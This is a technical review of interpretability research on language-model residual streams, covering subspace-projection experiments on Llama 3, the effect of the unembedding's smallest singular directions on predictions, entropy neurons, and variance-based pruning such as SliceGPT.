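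RMSNorm removes the stream's length before any component uses it, so a longer stream cannot by itself cause longer writes that lengthen it further. A write can grow only if the stream turns towards a direction to which some component responds strongly. Sun and colleagues found such directions in Llama's MLPs, where the response grows with the square of the input's component along a trigger direction. In Llama 3 8B, the last layer's MLP normally cancels the resulting massive activations. A projection could turn an ordinary token's stream towards the trigger direction, or it could change the last MLP's input so that the MLP no longer cancels the massive activations.

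The trigger can be small. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts massive activations of about 400 in LLaMA-3.2-1B with a "gating channel" that averages about 8.8 in the affected token's embedding. Nobody has checked whether this mechanism caused the long writes under projection. If it did, most of the extra length at n = 1,000 should come from one or two MLPs and lie in a few coordinates.

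The oversized writes make the figure of 1,886 harder to interpret. After normalization, a few of them can make everything else in the stream very small, so the loss may stay high even when the retained directions hold all the information the text needs. The threshold would then mark the number of directions at which the writes stop being oversized.

The author also removed one direction at a time. Removing those with larger singular values generally had a larger effect, with clear exceptions, but reordering the directions by this effect made the loss recover more slowly.

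### The missing MLP writes

The author then found a bug that had left the MLP writes out of the decomposition. If the projection still applied to both attention and MLP writes, as the author intended, it confined the MLP writes to a subspace fitted only to the attention writes.

The omission could matter a great deal, because MLP outputs need far more directions than attention outputs. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* projected one kind of activation at a time, in the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, onto that activation's own leading directions. To recover 99% of the loss caused by setting the activations to zero, attention outputs needed 39.1% of the dimensions and MLP outputs needed 95.3%.

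tailcalled's post doesn't mention the bug, and neither do the four comments below it, all by tailcalled. The post describes the stack as if it held each layer's full write. However, it gives the same figure, 1,886, as the notes, and a decomposition that included the MLP writes would hardly have produced exactly the same number. The published figure therefore almost certainly comes from the faulty code. It is unknown whether tailcalled fixed the code before a later run on 1,291 texts.

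The relativity text provides separate evidence that something was wrong. Suppose the stack contains every write that the projection acts on. Once n reaches the rank of the stack, every write lies within the retained subspace. The first layer's write then passes through unchanged, so the second layer gets its normal input and produces its normal write, which also passes through unchanged, and so on to the last layer. The loss must equal the original loss. Since a matrix can't have a higher rank than it has rows, this happens at the latest when

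n = 32 × (number of tokens)

if the stack has one row per layer and token. The notes count 2,272 writes for one continuation of the meaning-of-life prompt, which is 32 × 71. The relativity text has roughly 74 tokens, which gives about 2,370 rows. Yet its threshold was 3,329, about 960 directions more than its stacked writes can define.

The bug would explain the excess. The first 2,370 directions span all the attention writes but not all the MLP writes, so the loss may stay high until more directions are added. Beyond the rank of the stack, all singular values are zero, and SVD software that returns a complete basis fills the remainder with perpendicular directions that the data don't determine. More than a quarter of the relativity "subspace" would then be arbitrary. Rounding error could also explain the excess. If the projected and original losses differ only by tiny numerical errors, a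 search that compares them to see which is lower can stop almost anywhere above the rank. Under either explanation, 3,329 doesn't measure how many dimensions a text about relativity needs.

If the bug were fixed, the limit would make thresholds depend on text length. A 20-token text could never need more than 640 directions, whatever its topic, while a text of 128 tokens or more could need all 4,096. Comparing topics therefore requires texts of equal length.

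Even at equal length, the count depends on whether the layers are pooled. Each component writes only 71 vectors while processing 71 tokens, and 71 vectors span at most 71 dimensions. If every attention component and every MLP had its own projection, fitted to its own writes, restoring the loss exactly would take at most 71 directions per component for the same text and model.

### Fitting and scoring on the same text

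The projection is fitted to the same text used to measure the loss, so a recovered loss may reflect that text's particular words more than its topic. tailcalled partly checked this by having the projected model generate new text. With the 1,886 directions for the prompt about the meaning of life, the model's loss on the original passage was back to normal, but it continued the prompt ungrammatically, with "to find happy. We is the meaning of life."

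Without a prompt, Llama-3-8B usually produces a mathematics question. With the 1,886 directions it also began with "Question", but then kept returning to the sentence "I is the only way to be happy." tailcalled correctly considered this semantically related to the original passage, which contains "It is the only way to be happy" twice. The stack included the writes that raise the logits of those words, at least from the attention components, while the writes needed for other words may have been cut. That alone would keep the output on topic, even if no direction represented the topic.

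The other three subspaces gave mixed results. With 3,329 directions, the model produced fluent text about relativity and, without a prompt, a question about harmonic motion. With 2,518, it kept the format of the word list but translated "butter" as "fromage" and "apple" as "orange". Without a prompt, it soon repeated "The" endlessly. The fluent case also kept the most dimensions, so it is weak evidence about topics. tailcalled didn't try the obvious comparison, a random subspace of 3,329 dimensions.

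A better test would fit the directions to one passage and measure the loss on another about the same subject. The fit also needs much more text, since the meaning-of-life passage provided about 70 vectors per layer. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* used 10 million activation vectors from a single layer and repeated the decomposition five times on different samples. The effective rank, which measures how evenly the singular values are spread, averaged 2,523 with a standard deviation of 0.4.

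### Overlap between pairs of texts

The word "random" in the post's title comes from comparing the four subspaces. tailcalled measured the overlap between two texts' subspaces as the sum of the squared entries of P₁P₂, where P₁ and P₂ are the projectors onto those subspaces. This sum equals tr(P₁P₂), which is n for identical subspaces of dimension n and 0 for perpendicular ones. The overlap between different texts was within about 1% of the value expected for random subspaces. The derivations below, which are not in the post, test that claim against the post's figures.

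Take a fixed subspace of dimension a in a space of d dimensions, and draw another of dimension b at random. No direction is favoured, so the average of P₂ over many draws must be a multiple of the identity matrix. The trace of P₂ is always b, so the multiple is b/d, and the expected overlap is

E tr(P₁P₂) = tr(P₁) · b/d = ab/d

For the texts about the meaning of life and relativity, this gives 1,886 × 3,329 / 4,096 ≈ 1,533.

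tailcalled used this number to estimate how many dimensions the subspaces share, but it also includes partial overlap. Two subspaces of these sizes in a 4,096-dimensional space must intersect in at least 1,886 + 3,329 − 4,096 = 1,119 dimensions, and random ones intersect in exactly that many. The remaining 414 come from pairs of directions at an angle to each other, each contributing the squared cosine of its angle. *Principal angles between random subspaces and polynomials in two free projections* (2021) derives how these angles are distributed when d is large.

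An error of 1% sounds like good agreement, but random subspaces would agree far better. The variance of the overlap is

2ab(d − a)(d − b) / (d²(d − 1)(d + 2))

which for this pair gives a standard deviation of about 0.3. A discrepancy of 1% is about 15, or more than 50 standard deviations. tailcalled doesn't report the sign of the errors, and low-precision arithmetic may have caused some of them. If they are real, though, they are evidence against independent random subspaces.

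A small average excess can also hide a lot of structure. Imagine many texts, and let F be the average of their projectors. The eigenvalues of F, written f₁ to f_d, give the share of texts that use each direction (a text can use a direction partly, if the direction lies at an angle to its subspace). Averaged over all pairs of texts, with f̄ as the mean of the shares,

- the actual overlap is tr(F²) = Σ fⱼ²
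- the chance overlap is d f̄²
- the difference is Σ fⱼ² − d f̄² = d · Var(f)

The average excess, divided by d, is therefore exactly the variance, across directions, of the share of texts that use each one. This average includes each text paired with itself, which makes little difference when there are many texts. For the four texts, f̄ is about 0.64, so the chance overlap is 0.41d. An excess of 1% over chance is then 0.0041d, and the standard deviation of the shares is √0.0041 ≈ 0.064, or about 6 percentage points. Many directions would be used by 57% of texts and many others by 70%.

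The same 1% could also come from a core that every text uses. If c directions belong to every subspace and the rest of each subspace is random, the excess for a pair is

c(d − a)(d − b) / (d(d − c))

When a and b are both 64% of d, a core of about 120 directions produces an excess of 1%. tailcalled had been looking for such a set of general-purpose directions and took the small errors as a sign that the subspaces had no structure. Comparing pairs was too insensitive a test to support that conclusion.

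### The spectrum over 1,291 texts

tailcalled also looked at all the subspaces together, by stacking their basis vectors into one matrix and decomposing it. The squared singular values are the eigenvalues of the sum of the projectors, so each one gives the number of texts that use a direction. For the four texts, the largest squared value was 4 and the smallest about an eighth of that.

This looks like a large difference between directions, but chance produces nearly the same one. For N independent random subspaces that each take up a share p of a large space, the squared singular values lie between

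Np + 1 − 2p ± 2√((N − 1)p(1 − p))

With N = 4 and p = 0.64, the limits are about 0.6 and 3.9. tailcalled rightly suspected that four texts were too few. An overnight run then repeated the analysis on 1,291 texts, mostly mathematics questions, that the model generated without a prompt.

With that many texts, chance can explain much less. Subtracting the average, pI, from each projector leaves a remainder whose square has trace dp(1 − p). For independent random subspaces, the product of two different remainders has an average trace of zero. The squared singular values therefore have a variance of Np(1 − p), which is at most 1,291/4 ≈ 323 because p(1 − p) can't exceed 1/4, and a standard deviation of at most 18.

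The free central limit theorem, which *Freely Independent Coin Tosses, Standard Young Tableaux, and the Kesten--McKay Law* (2020) illustrates, is a version of the ordinary central limit theorem for large random matrices. The eigenvalues of a sum of many independent random matrices follow a semicircle instead of a bell curve, and a semicircle ends two standard deviations from its centre. For 1,291 random subspaces, all the squared singular values should therefore lie within two standard deviations, or about 36, of their mean, a range of at most about 72.

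The singular values in tailcalled's plot run from about 25 to 36, so their squares run from about 625 to nearly 1,291, the number of texts and the maximum possible. This range of about 670 is more than nine times the widest that chance allows. Some directions belonged to nearly every text's subspace and others to only about half, so the largest experiment in the post contradicts the post's title. The beginning-of-sequence token, which produces the same writes in every text, can explain only a small part of this variation because it adds at most 32 identical rows to the attention stacks.

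tailcalled drew a different conclusion from the plot: since even the least-used direction appeared in about half the texts, Llama-3-8B has no directions reserved for a particular domain. But a text's subspace can also contain directions that the text doesn't need, because the search keeps everything ranked above the threshold. Suppose each text really needs 30% of the directions and keeps another 34% at random from the remaining 70%. A direction that no text needs would then still appear in 34/70, or 49%, of the subspaces. The minimum in the plot is 625/1,291, or 48%. The match is a coincidence of the chosen numbers, but it shows that a minimum near one half is compatible with many unused directions. A sample consisting mostly of mathematics questions is also a poor place to look for directions reserved for other subjects.

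### Three explanations

tailcalled offered three explanations for the apparent lack of structure. According to the first, models are so short of dimensions that they store many features in overlapping directions (superposition) and so use every direction they have. This would explain why no direction is idle. It doesn't explain why a short passage should need half the stream, since superposition allows many features to exist but usually assumes that only a few are active at once. The hypothesis is also unsettled: *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* points out that the success of methods based on superposition is not a direct test of it.

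Another possibility, with better support, is that directions mean different things in different layers, so pooling the layers mixes these meanings. Sun and colleagues found that, in Llama and Qwen models, what the middle layers write to the coordinates with massive activations is usually two to three orders of magnitude smaller than the activations themselves. The same coordinates therefore have a special role in the few layers that create or cancel the activations. Decomposing each layer separately would avoid the mixing, but it would need a text of thousands of tokens, because each token gives only one row per layer.

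With enough data from one layer, a difference between kinds of text does appear. In the middle layer of Qwen3-8B, *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* reports these effective ranks, again out of 4,096:

| Activations | Chinese text | Code from GitHub |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention outputs | 2,356 | 2,410 |
| MLP outputs | 3,558 | 3,495 |
| Residual stream | 3,140 | 2,000 |

The residual stream is much more concentrated on code, while that layer's writes are about equally spread out on both. This may be one reason an analysis of writes found so little that was specific to a text. However, effective rank only measures how spread out the activations are, and two equally large subspaces can still point in different directions.

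The remaining explanation is that the network learns general methods of reasoning that it applies to every text, instead of memorizing separate facts and procedures. The experiment can hardly test this, because a direction that appears in half the subspaces might carry a general skill, a fact about arithmetic that half the questions need, or nothing.

tailcalled was open about how many choices could have gone differently, among them ranking by singular value, using probabilities instead of the KL divergence, and classing each direction as simply used or unused. A more informative repetition would include the MLP writes, use long texts of equal length, and compare the overlap between two texts on the same subject with the overlap between texts on different subjects. Effects of length, threshold and shared grammar would then be much the same in both groups, and any remaining difference would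 be evidence that topics have directions of their own.

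## The smallest directions of the unembedding at the final layer

In all ten models that Xu tested, changes in the bottom band after the last layer altered the predictions far more than their small effect on the logits would suggest. This is surprising because only the final normalization and the unembedding remain at that point, so deleting the band would seem to lose almost nothing. In the middle layers, later attention heads and MLPs can still use it.

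### Two weightings of the same pairs

An intervention on the final state changes the logit of each token t by δₜ. The logit distance D is the squared length of the vector of these changes after centring, and it counts every token equally. The prediction change is the KL divergence between the old and new predictions. For small changes, it is close to the Fisher term F, which is half the variance of the δₜ with each token weighted by its probability.

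Both D and F are sums over pairs of tokens. For any weights wₜ that add up to one, the weighted variance is

Var(δ) = Σ wₜ wₛ (δₜ − δₛ)²

where the sum takes each pair once. (Multiplying out the square and summing over all t and s gives 2Σwₜδₜ² − 2(Σwₜδₜ)². This is twice the variance, and it counts each pair twice.) With equal weights of 1/V for V tokens, the variance is D/V. With the model's probabilities as weights, it is 2F. Therefore

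- D = (1/V) Σ (δₜ − δₛ)²
- 2F = Σ pₜ pₛ (δₜ − δₛ)²

The 128,256 tokens of Llama-3.1-8B form about 8.2 billion pairs. The logit distance weights all pairs equally, although almost every pair includes a token that is implausible as the next one. A pair contributes to the Fisher term only if both tokens are plausible.

In the earlier example, "She poured the milk into the", let "cup" and "glass" each have a probability of 0.5. Raising one logit by ε and lowering the other by ε gives D = 2ε² and F = ε²/2. The table uses ε = 0.2 and compares this change with changes to tokens that each have a probability of one in a million.

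| Change | Logit distance | Fisher term |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "cup" up by 0.2, "glass" down by 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| One improbable token up by 0.2, another down by 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.00000004 |
| 500 improbable tokens up by 0.2, 500 others down by 0.2 | 40 | 0.00002 |

The last change shifts the logits by 500 times the squared length of the first, but affects the prediction a thousandth as much.

A direction with a small singular value can therefore matter if the few plausible tokens differ along it while the rest of the vocabulary doesn't. Consider a vocabulary of four tokens and a stream of two dimensions:

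| Token | Component along v₁ | Component along v₂ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| cup | 3 | 1 |
| glass | 3 | −1 |
| sky | −3 | 0 |
| seven | −3 | 0 |

The singular values are 6 for v₁, which separates containers from everything else, and 1.41 for v₂, which separates "cup" from "glass". Suppose the final state is (1, 1) and the next word is "cup".

| Final state | Logits, in the same order | Logit distance | NLL |
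| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1), unchanged | 4, 2, −3, −3 | 0 | 0.13 |
| (0, 1), v₁ deleted | 1, −1, 0, 0 | 36 | 0.63 |
| (1, 0), v₂ deleted | 3, 3, −3, −3 | 2 | 0.70 |

Deleting either direction loses about half a nat, although the logit distances differ by a factor of 18. Only measuring real unembeddings can show whether they are arranged like this.

### The bottom band against random changes

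Xu used seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B, and two Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. Each model read web texts of 128 tokens. At the last token of each of 1,024 test documents, Xu replaced the final state's bottom-band component with its mean over other texts. Xu compared the effects with those of changes of the same length in eight random subspaces, keeping the final normalization's scale fixed. Xu chose many of the comparisons in advance and labelled the others as descriptive.

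The squared length of the logit change was only 0.09 to 0.29 times as large for bottom-band changes as for random ones, but the average prediction change was several times as large in every model. It was 3.5 and 4.1 times as large in the two Qwen models, and 7.7 and 8.5 times as large when Xu left out the few directions in those models that have almost no effect on the logits. Bottom-band changes also raised the loss more. They changed the most probable token in 25 to 48% of documents, compared with 10 to 29% for random changes. The share of documents in which the most probable token was correct fell by 3 to 20 percentage points, compared with at most 4 for random changes.

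Few individual documents match these averages. Xu defines the loss excess as the rise in loss from changing the band minus the average rise from changing random subspaces. Its median was between −0.13 and 0.02 nats, so for a typical document the bottom band mattered no more to the loss than a random subspace. The 10% of documents with the largest excess accounted for 63 to 115% of the total. This share can exceed 100% because the other documents' excesses can sum to a negative number. An experimenter with a few dozen texts could easily miss or overstate the effect.

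### The consequence spectrum

To find out where in the ranking this mismatch occurs, Xu calculated the Fisher term per unit of logit distance for all twenty bands and called the result the consequence spectrum. For band b it is

C_b = (ΣF / ΣD for changes in band b) / (ΣF / ΣD for random changes)

with the sums running over documents. A value of 1 means that the band's changes affect the prediction as much, for their logit distance, as random changes do. There is no need to match lengths, because F and D both grow with the square of the change.

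It might seem that dividing by a small logit distance must produce a large value for the bottom band, but the singular value cancels. A step of length ε along the singular direction vᵢ moves the centred logits by εσᵢuᵢ, where uᵢ is the unit vector that gives the pattern of change across the vocabulary. Then

- D = ε²σᵢ²
- F = ½ ε²σᵢ² Var_p(uᵢ)
- F/D = ½ Var_p(uᵢ)

Dividing F by D cancels the singular value and leaves only the pattern. In the four-token example, with the probability split evenly between "cup" and "glass", F/D is 0 for v₁ and 0.25 for v₂, and it would still be 0.25 if v₂'s singular value were a hundred times as large. Similarly, multiplying all of a band's singular values by the same number leaves C_b unchanged.

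Over most of the spectrum, C_b stayed within about a factor of two of random. It rose steeply over the last few bands and peaked at the bottom band in all ten models. In one run, it reached 12 to 38 there, compared with 0.4 to 2.5 for an equally large subspace containing the directions along which the final states vary most. The singular value is therefore a reasonable guide to importance for most directions, but a poor one for those with the smallest singular values.

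Xu also compared the changes in the bottom band with random changes of the same length, drawn either from that band or from the whole stream. Random changes in the band had a larger Fisher term on average than those from the whole stream, although the unembedding amplifies them less. The actual changes had an even larger Fisher term, so the final states vary along the more sensitive directions in the band.

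The peak at the bottom band appeared in all 56 further combinations of model, text and position, including code, positions as early as the 8th token, and two instruction-tuned models. The result of the equal-length comparison held in 55 of them. The exception was Qwen3-8B at the 8th token of code, where Xu could not establish that the prediction change or the loss was larger than for random changes.

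### Evidence from the leading candidates

If Xu's explanation is right, the unembedding vectors of the most probable tokens should differ a lot along the bottom band. If w₁ and w₂ are the vectors of the two most probable tokens, adding a vector d to the final state changes the difference between their logits by d · (w₁ − w₂), so the relevant quantity is the share of the squared length of w₁ − w₂ that lies in the band. This share would be 5% for a random direction. For two tokens drawn uniformly from the vocabulary, it equals the band's share of the squared singular values, about 2%.

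Two tokens drawn according to how often the model predicts them had 7.2 to 10.8 times the share of the uniform pair. The two leading candidates for the actual context had 1.29 to 1.59 times the share of that frequency-weighted pair. The leading candidates' share was 18 to 28% at the 8th and 32nd tokens of web text. Most of the effect is thus a general property of frequent tokens, which differ from one another along the smallest directions, and the particular context adds a smaller amount. Wu, Cui and colleagues likewise found that the two ends of the spectrum have the strongest influence on the scores of common tokens.

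The ratio of the leading pair's share to the uniform pair's closely follows the consequence spectrum across the twenty bands, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.98 between their logarithms. This is weaker support than it appears, because the two curves measure almost the same thing. A unit step along vᵢ changes the difference between the two leading logits by σᵢ(uᵢ₁ − uᵢ₂), and squaring this and dividing by σᵢ² leaves (uᵢ₁ − uᵢ₂)². If the two tokens hold nearly all the probability, F/D is ½p₁p₂(uᵢ₁ − uᵢ₂)², the same quantity times a factor that doesn't depend on the direction. A high correlation therefore mainly confirms that the leading pair dominates the Fisher term.

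Xu sorted the documents by the leading pair's share and divided them into ten groups. The average loss excess was near or below zero in every group with a mean share under 5%, and it rose only above that level. This explains why a minority of documents accounts for the total excess.

Xu also split the prediction change into three parts. If m is the leading pair's total probability, the KL divergence is exactly

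KL(p‖p′) = KL(pair against the rest) + m · KL(within the pair) + (1 − m) · KL(among the rest)

The bottom band's excess over random changes divided as follows across the ten models:

| Where the probability moved | Share of the excess |
| --- | --- |
| Between the leading pair and all other tokens | 44 to 64% |
| Within the leading pair | 27 to 51% |
| Among the other tokens | 1 to 15% |

Nearly all of the excess involves the leading candidates, but in most cases less of it comes from probability moving between "cup" and "glass" than from probability moving between these two and the rest of the vocabulary. In eight of the ten models, when the band's change replaced the top token, the former runner-up took its place less often than under random changes. The milk example is therefore a better illustration of the mathematics than of what usually happens.

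### Temperature and donors

Dividing all logits by a softmax temperature T spreads the probability over more tokens as T rises. As T grows, all the pₜ approach 1/V, the weights in the Fisher term become equal, and the ratio of the band's prediction change to that of random changes must approach the ratio of their logit distances. Xu found that the prediction ratio fell from between 3.6 and 10.4 at T = 0.5 to between 0.09 and 0.30 at T = 8. The mathematics guarantees the limit, but it does not guarantee that the ratio would stay above one at temperatures moderately above normal, as it did.

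The loss excess was also smaller when predictions were naturally more spread out. In the Pythia models, it averaged 0.23 to 2.02 nats for the third of documents with the lowest entropy (a measure of how evenly the probability is spread) and 0.01 to 0.33 nats for the third with the highest.

In another test, Xu replaced a document's bottom-band component with a donor document's. If the component helps to choose between candidates, the prediction should move towards the donor's. With random donors, the prediction didn't move this way, at least between the recipient's two leading candidates. Compared with random replacements, the swap closed an additional fraction of between −0.05 and 0.03 of the gap between the two documents' log-odds, and every interval included zero. However, random donors make a poor test, because the model typically gave the recipient's candidates a probability of only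 one in a million to one in ten thousand in the donor document.

Xu then chose donors whose top token was the recipient's runner-up. In nine models, replacing the recipient's band with the donor's closed a median of 15 to 54% of the gap, beyond what random replacements closed. The donor's top token became the prediction in 48 to 66% of documents, against 22 to 40% for random replacements. This is the best evidence that the band's content helps select the next token. But the transfer was no larger than the geometry predicts, which is the band's share of w₁ − w₂ minus a random subspace's share. The bottom band seems to hold its share of an ordinary difference between candidate tokens, and nothing suggests that it is a dedicated mechanism for switching between them.

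The evidence for the explanation is weaker in Qwen3-8B. The matched donors closed a median of 13% of the gap (interval −1 to 27%), so Xu counts the transfer as not established. Xu also could not establish that the bottom band's changes put a larger share of their prediction change within the leading pair than random changes do, as the difference was 0.02 (interval −0.04 to 0.08). The near-zero directions may be partly responsible, because they add length to the change without moving the logits. Without them, the donor result became 15% (interval 4 to 24%), though Xu had not planned that comparison as a test. The main result still holds in Qwen3-8B, and its excess lies mostly between the leading pair and the other tokens.

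Xu suggests that training may produce this arrangement. In simplified linear models, gradient descent keeps enlarging the part of the output weights that rules out implausible tokens, while the part that sets the odds among plausible ones stays finite. Distinctions between plausible tokens would then end up with small singular values. The data fit this half of the idea. In every model, the share of the prediction change that falls within the leading pair, measured against the same share for random changes, is higher for the bottom band than for the top band. The data show little sign of the other half, that the top directions specialize in ruling tokens out.

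### The top band still costs as much or more

The top band of the final state still usually affects the loss more than the bottom band. When Xu replaced the top band's component with its mean, the loss rose by 0.96 to 1.75 nats in nine models. The same replacement in the bottom band raised it by 0.17 to 1.23 nats in those models. The bottom band had the larger effect only in Llama-3.1-8B, where replacing it raised the loss by 0.79 nats, compared with 0.60 for the top band.

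The top band has an effect because its changes move the logits very far, as deleting v₁ does in the four-token example, even though its value in the consequence spectrum is only 0.4 to 2.4. Per unit of length, the Fisher term is above random at both ends of the spectrum and lowest in the middle. It would therefore also be a mistake to reverse the usual ranking and keep only the smallest directions.

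### Entropy neurons

Some neurons in the last MLP also write into the smallest singular directions but affect the prediction in a different way. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., NeurIPS 2024) studied neurons that earlier work called entropy neurons, which have large output weights but hardly move the logits directly. Training penalizes large weights, so these neurons presumably do something useful. In GPT-2 Small, the unembedding's singular values drop almost to zero around the 755th of 768, and the entropy neurons write almost exclusively into the few directions after that point.

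These directions affect the logits through the final normalization. A vector that the unembedding maps to zero still lengthens the residual stream, so the normalization shrinks everything else. Suppose the vector is three quarters as long as the rest of the stream and perpendicular to it. The total length grows by a factor of √(1 + 0.75²) = 1.25, so all the logits shrink to 80% of their original size. If the top token's logit is 3 higher than that of its only rival, the gap falls to 2.4 and the top token's probability falls from 0.95 to 0.92. The model becomes less confident, but the order of the tokens stays the same.

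To test this, Stolfo and colleagues set single neurons to their average value, both with the normalization's scale free to change and with it held fixed. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the effect on the loss was about the same both ways. For six entropy neurons, holding the scale fixed made the effect much smaller, in some cases a small fraction of its full size. According to Xu's summary of their results, the scale accounts for about 80% of these neurons' effect in GPT-2 and LLaMA-2 7B but only about 40% in Pythia.

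One of these neurons in GPT-2 Small slightly raises the loss when the model is right and prevents very high losses when the model is confidently wrong. Stolfo and colleagues gave the model passages of 100 tokens followed by an exact repeat, which makes the next token easy to predict. Limiting this neuron to its average value from the first occurrence lowered the entropy of the predictions on the repeat by up to 70%, so the neuron had been reducing the model's confidence.

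The bottom band affects predictions directly through the logits and indirectly through the length of the stream. Xu's main result cannot come from the indirect effect, since the scale stayed fixed. In the 56 further combinations, letting the scale change multiplied the ratio of the band's effect on predictions to that of random changes by only 1.00 to 1.21, so most of the band's disproportionate effect is direct.

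Stolfo and colleagues call these directions an effective null space, a name that fits some models better than others. They used the bottom 12 directions in GPT-2 Small and the bottom 40 in LLaMA-2 7B, between 1 and 2% of the residual stream's dimensions, whereas Xu's band holds 5%. Xu found no near-zero singular values in the Pythia models, which may be why more of the entropy neurons' effect is direct in those models.

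### Two studies that found little change

*HARP*, since published at ICLR, reports that the tokens a model would choose still rank at the top after the bottom 5% of directions are removed from the final state. It presents this as evidence that these directions hold reasoning which the unembedding filters out. In the peer-reviewed paper *Calibration Across Layers*, Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025) also decomposed the unembedding. According to Xu, they found that removing the smallest 5 to 15% of singular values left accuracy largely unchanged.

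The choice of score can explain much of this. Suppose a model gives the four options of a multiple-choice question probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.05, and removing directions changes them to 0.45, 0.40, 0.075 and 0.075. The first option is still the most likely, so accuracy doesn't change. But the KL divergence is 0.13 nats, and if the first option is correct, the loss rises by 0.44 nats. Rank is nearly as insensitive as accuracy, because a token that falls from first place to second or third is still near the top of a vocabulary of 128,256.

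*HARP*'s ranking test also has no random removals for comparison, so the rankings might have survived the removal of almost any 5%. Xu repeated the removal in Llama-3.1-8B, one of *HARP*'s two models, using directions from the raw unembedding. The original top token stayed first in 47% of documents, compared with 68% after random removals of equal length, and the prediction change was 4.3 times as large. The Qwen models, where the two scores disagreed, are a less informative test because the band held 47% and 69% of the state's squared length, so both kinds of removal did severe damage.

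The rerun doesn't prove that *HARP*'s ranking result was wrong, because *HARP* used short question-answering prompts and Xu used running web text. In Xu's data, the loss excess was largest where the predictions were most concentrated, so we can't assume that short factual answers are safe just because the model is confident about them. Running both scores on *HARP*'s prompts would settle whether its result holds.

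*HARP*'s main application shows that the bottom band contains useful information. The researchers trained a small network to detect false answers from the band's components alone. On one set of questions, it rated a random false answer as more suspicious than a random correct one 84.0% of the time for a Qwen model and 89.4% for Llama. With randomly selected singular directions, the figures were 67.6% and 59.5%. *HARP* attributes this to reasoning that never reaches the output. Xu's results suggest another explanation: the band holds much of the difference between the leading candidates, so the detector may be measuring how close the decision was. Training a detector on the leading logits would help distinguish these explanations.

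Joshi and colleagues mainly studied calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. They grouped answers by confidence and averaged the gap between the two over the groups. In Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, accuracy on humanities questions levelled off at layer 26, but this gap kept growing until layer 28 and then shrank up to layer 31. They conclude that the last layers correct the model's confidence after its answer is settled. They read the intermediate layers with the logit lens, which can be inaccurate when the model represents information differently before the last layer, so some of the apparent overconfidence may come from the lens. Still, entropy neurons would produce this kind of late correction, which changes confidence but not the answer, and measuring accuracy would not detect it. Joshi and colleagues themselves describe the tail of the spectrum as crucial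 for predictions and calibration, so their accuracy result does not justify discarding it.

### The attention sink and the final state

The attention sink cannot explain Xu's result, because it works through later heads that attend to Token 0, and there are no heads after the last layer. Xu also changed only the state of the last token in each text. The bottom band can have both functions because they occur in different places. It can carry a constant vector in Token 0's stream through the middle layers and also carry differences between candidate tokens in the final state used for the prediction. Cancedda's own maps of LLaMA 2 contain a sign of the second function, since, as Xu points out, removing the band after the final layers raised the loss more than removing a random subspace of the same rank.

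Xu's result weakens one possible explanation for why the sink vector lies in the bottom band, which is that copies of it would barely disturb the prediction there. Vectors in this band can disturb the prediction more than most vectors of the same length. If a head copied part of the sink vector into another token's stream without rotating it out of the band, the copy could shift the odds between the leading candidates unless a later layer cancelled it. The band may suit the sink vector for some other reason, or the heads' output matrices may keep copies from disturbing the prediction.

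Cancedda's swap experiment is harder to reconcile with Xu's findings. When he exchanged components between texts, the loss did not drop suddenly when he restored the bottom band. After the last layer, this exchange replaces the component that Xu found to matter, and in every model Xu's own exchanges between random documents raised the loss more than random replacements did. Perhaps exchanging the neighbouring bands in LLaMA 2 had already raised the loss so much that exchanging the bottom band too made no visible difference, or perhaps a few tenths of a nat are not visible on a map that also covers much larger losses. Xu didn't include LLaMA 2, so repeating the equal-length comparison on its final states would be the obvious test.

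## Ranking directions by variance or by effect on the output

The harm from deleting a direction depends on both the size of the deleted component and how the rest of the model responds to the deletion. The singular values of recorded activations reflect only the size, and those of the unembedding reflect at most the response. To compute a likelihood curve, researchers usually restore directions from the largest singular value down, assuming that larger means more important, but this order can differ from a ranking by effect on the output.

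The two rankings can differ completely. The attention sink's long vector in LLaMA 2 ranks last by the unembedding but would probably rank first by activation variance. Xu found a smaller difference near the output, where the bottom band held 1.5 to 6.6 times its proportional share of the variance, averaged over the two layers before the last.

### Deleting the low-variance directions

SliceGPT, a compression method that Ashkboos and colleagues published in 2024, applies the variance ranking to a whole model. It relies on the fact that rotating the stream doesn't change the model's output if the weight matrices rotate with it. *Output-Aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*, a preprint by Thrash, Chen and Kolouri (2026), builds on this method.

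1. Run the model on a calibration text and compute the second-moment matrix C of the stream vectors at one layer.
2. Rotate the stream so that its coordinates are the eigenvectors of C.
3. Delete the coordinates with the smallest eigenvalues, together with the matching rows and columns of the weight matrices.
4. Pass the text through the part already pruned, and repeat at the next site.

This makes the model narrower, whereas a spectral filter leaves the width unchanged. Since every layer has its own principal axes, SliceGPT adds a small matrix to the residual connection to convert one layer's axes into the next layer's. Step 4 matters too, because it lets later axes adapt to the errors from earlier deletions. Tailcalled's experiment on Llama 3 also projected at every layer, but it took the directions from the unmodified model.

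If the columns of U are the deleted directions, the average squared length removed is Tr(UᵀCU). Deleting the eigenvectors of C with the smallest eigenvalues minimizes this quantity. SliceGPT doesn't subtract the mean, so "variance" here means the mean square. But this criterion treats errors of equal length as equally harmful, whatever their direction.

### Multiplying variance by sensitivity

Thrash and colleagues replaced the squared length with an estimate of the KL divergence. Let δ be a change to one token's stream vector. The KL divergence between the old and new predictions has its minimum at δ = 0, so its first-order term vanishes there. What remains for small changes is

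KL ≈ ½ δᵀHδ

where H is a matrix of second derivatives that describes how sensitive the prediction is to each direction. At the final layer this is Xu's Fisher term.

Deleting a unit direction u means δ = −(u · x)u, which gives ½ (u · x)² uᵀHu. If H is the same for all tokens, the average over tokens is

expected KL ≈ ½ (uᵀCu)(uᵀHu)

or half the mean square along u times the sensitivity along u. If H is a multiple of the identity, every direction is equally sensitive and the ranking is SliceGPT's.

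Suppose the only plausible next tokens are "cup" and "glass", each with a probability of 0.5. If a step of length one along a direction changes the gap between their logits by g, the sensitivity is g²/4.

| | A | B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Component of the stream | +3 or −3 | +1 or −1 |
| Mean square | 9 | 1 |
| Change in the logit gap per unit step | 0.2 | 2 |
| Sensitivity | 0.01 | 1 |
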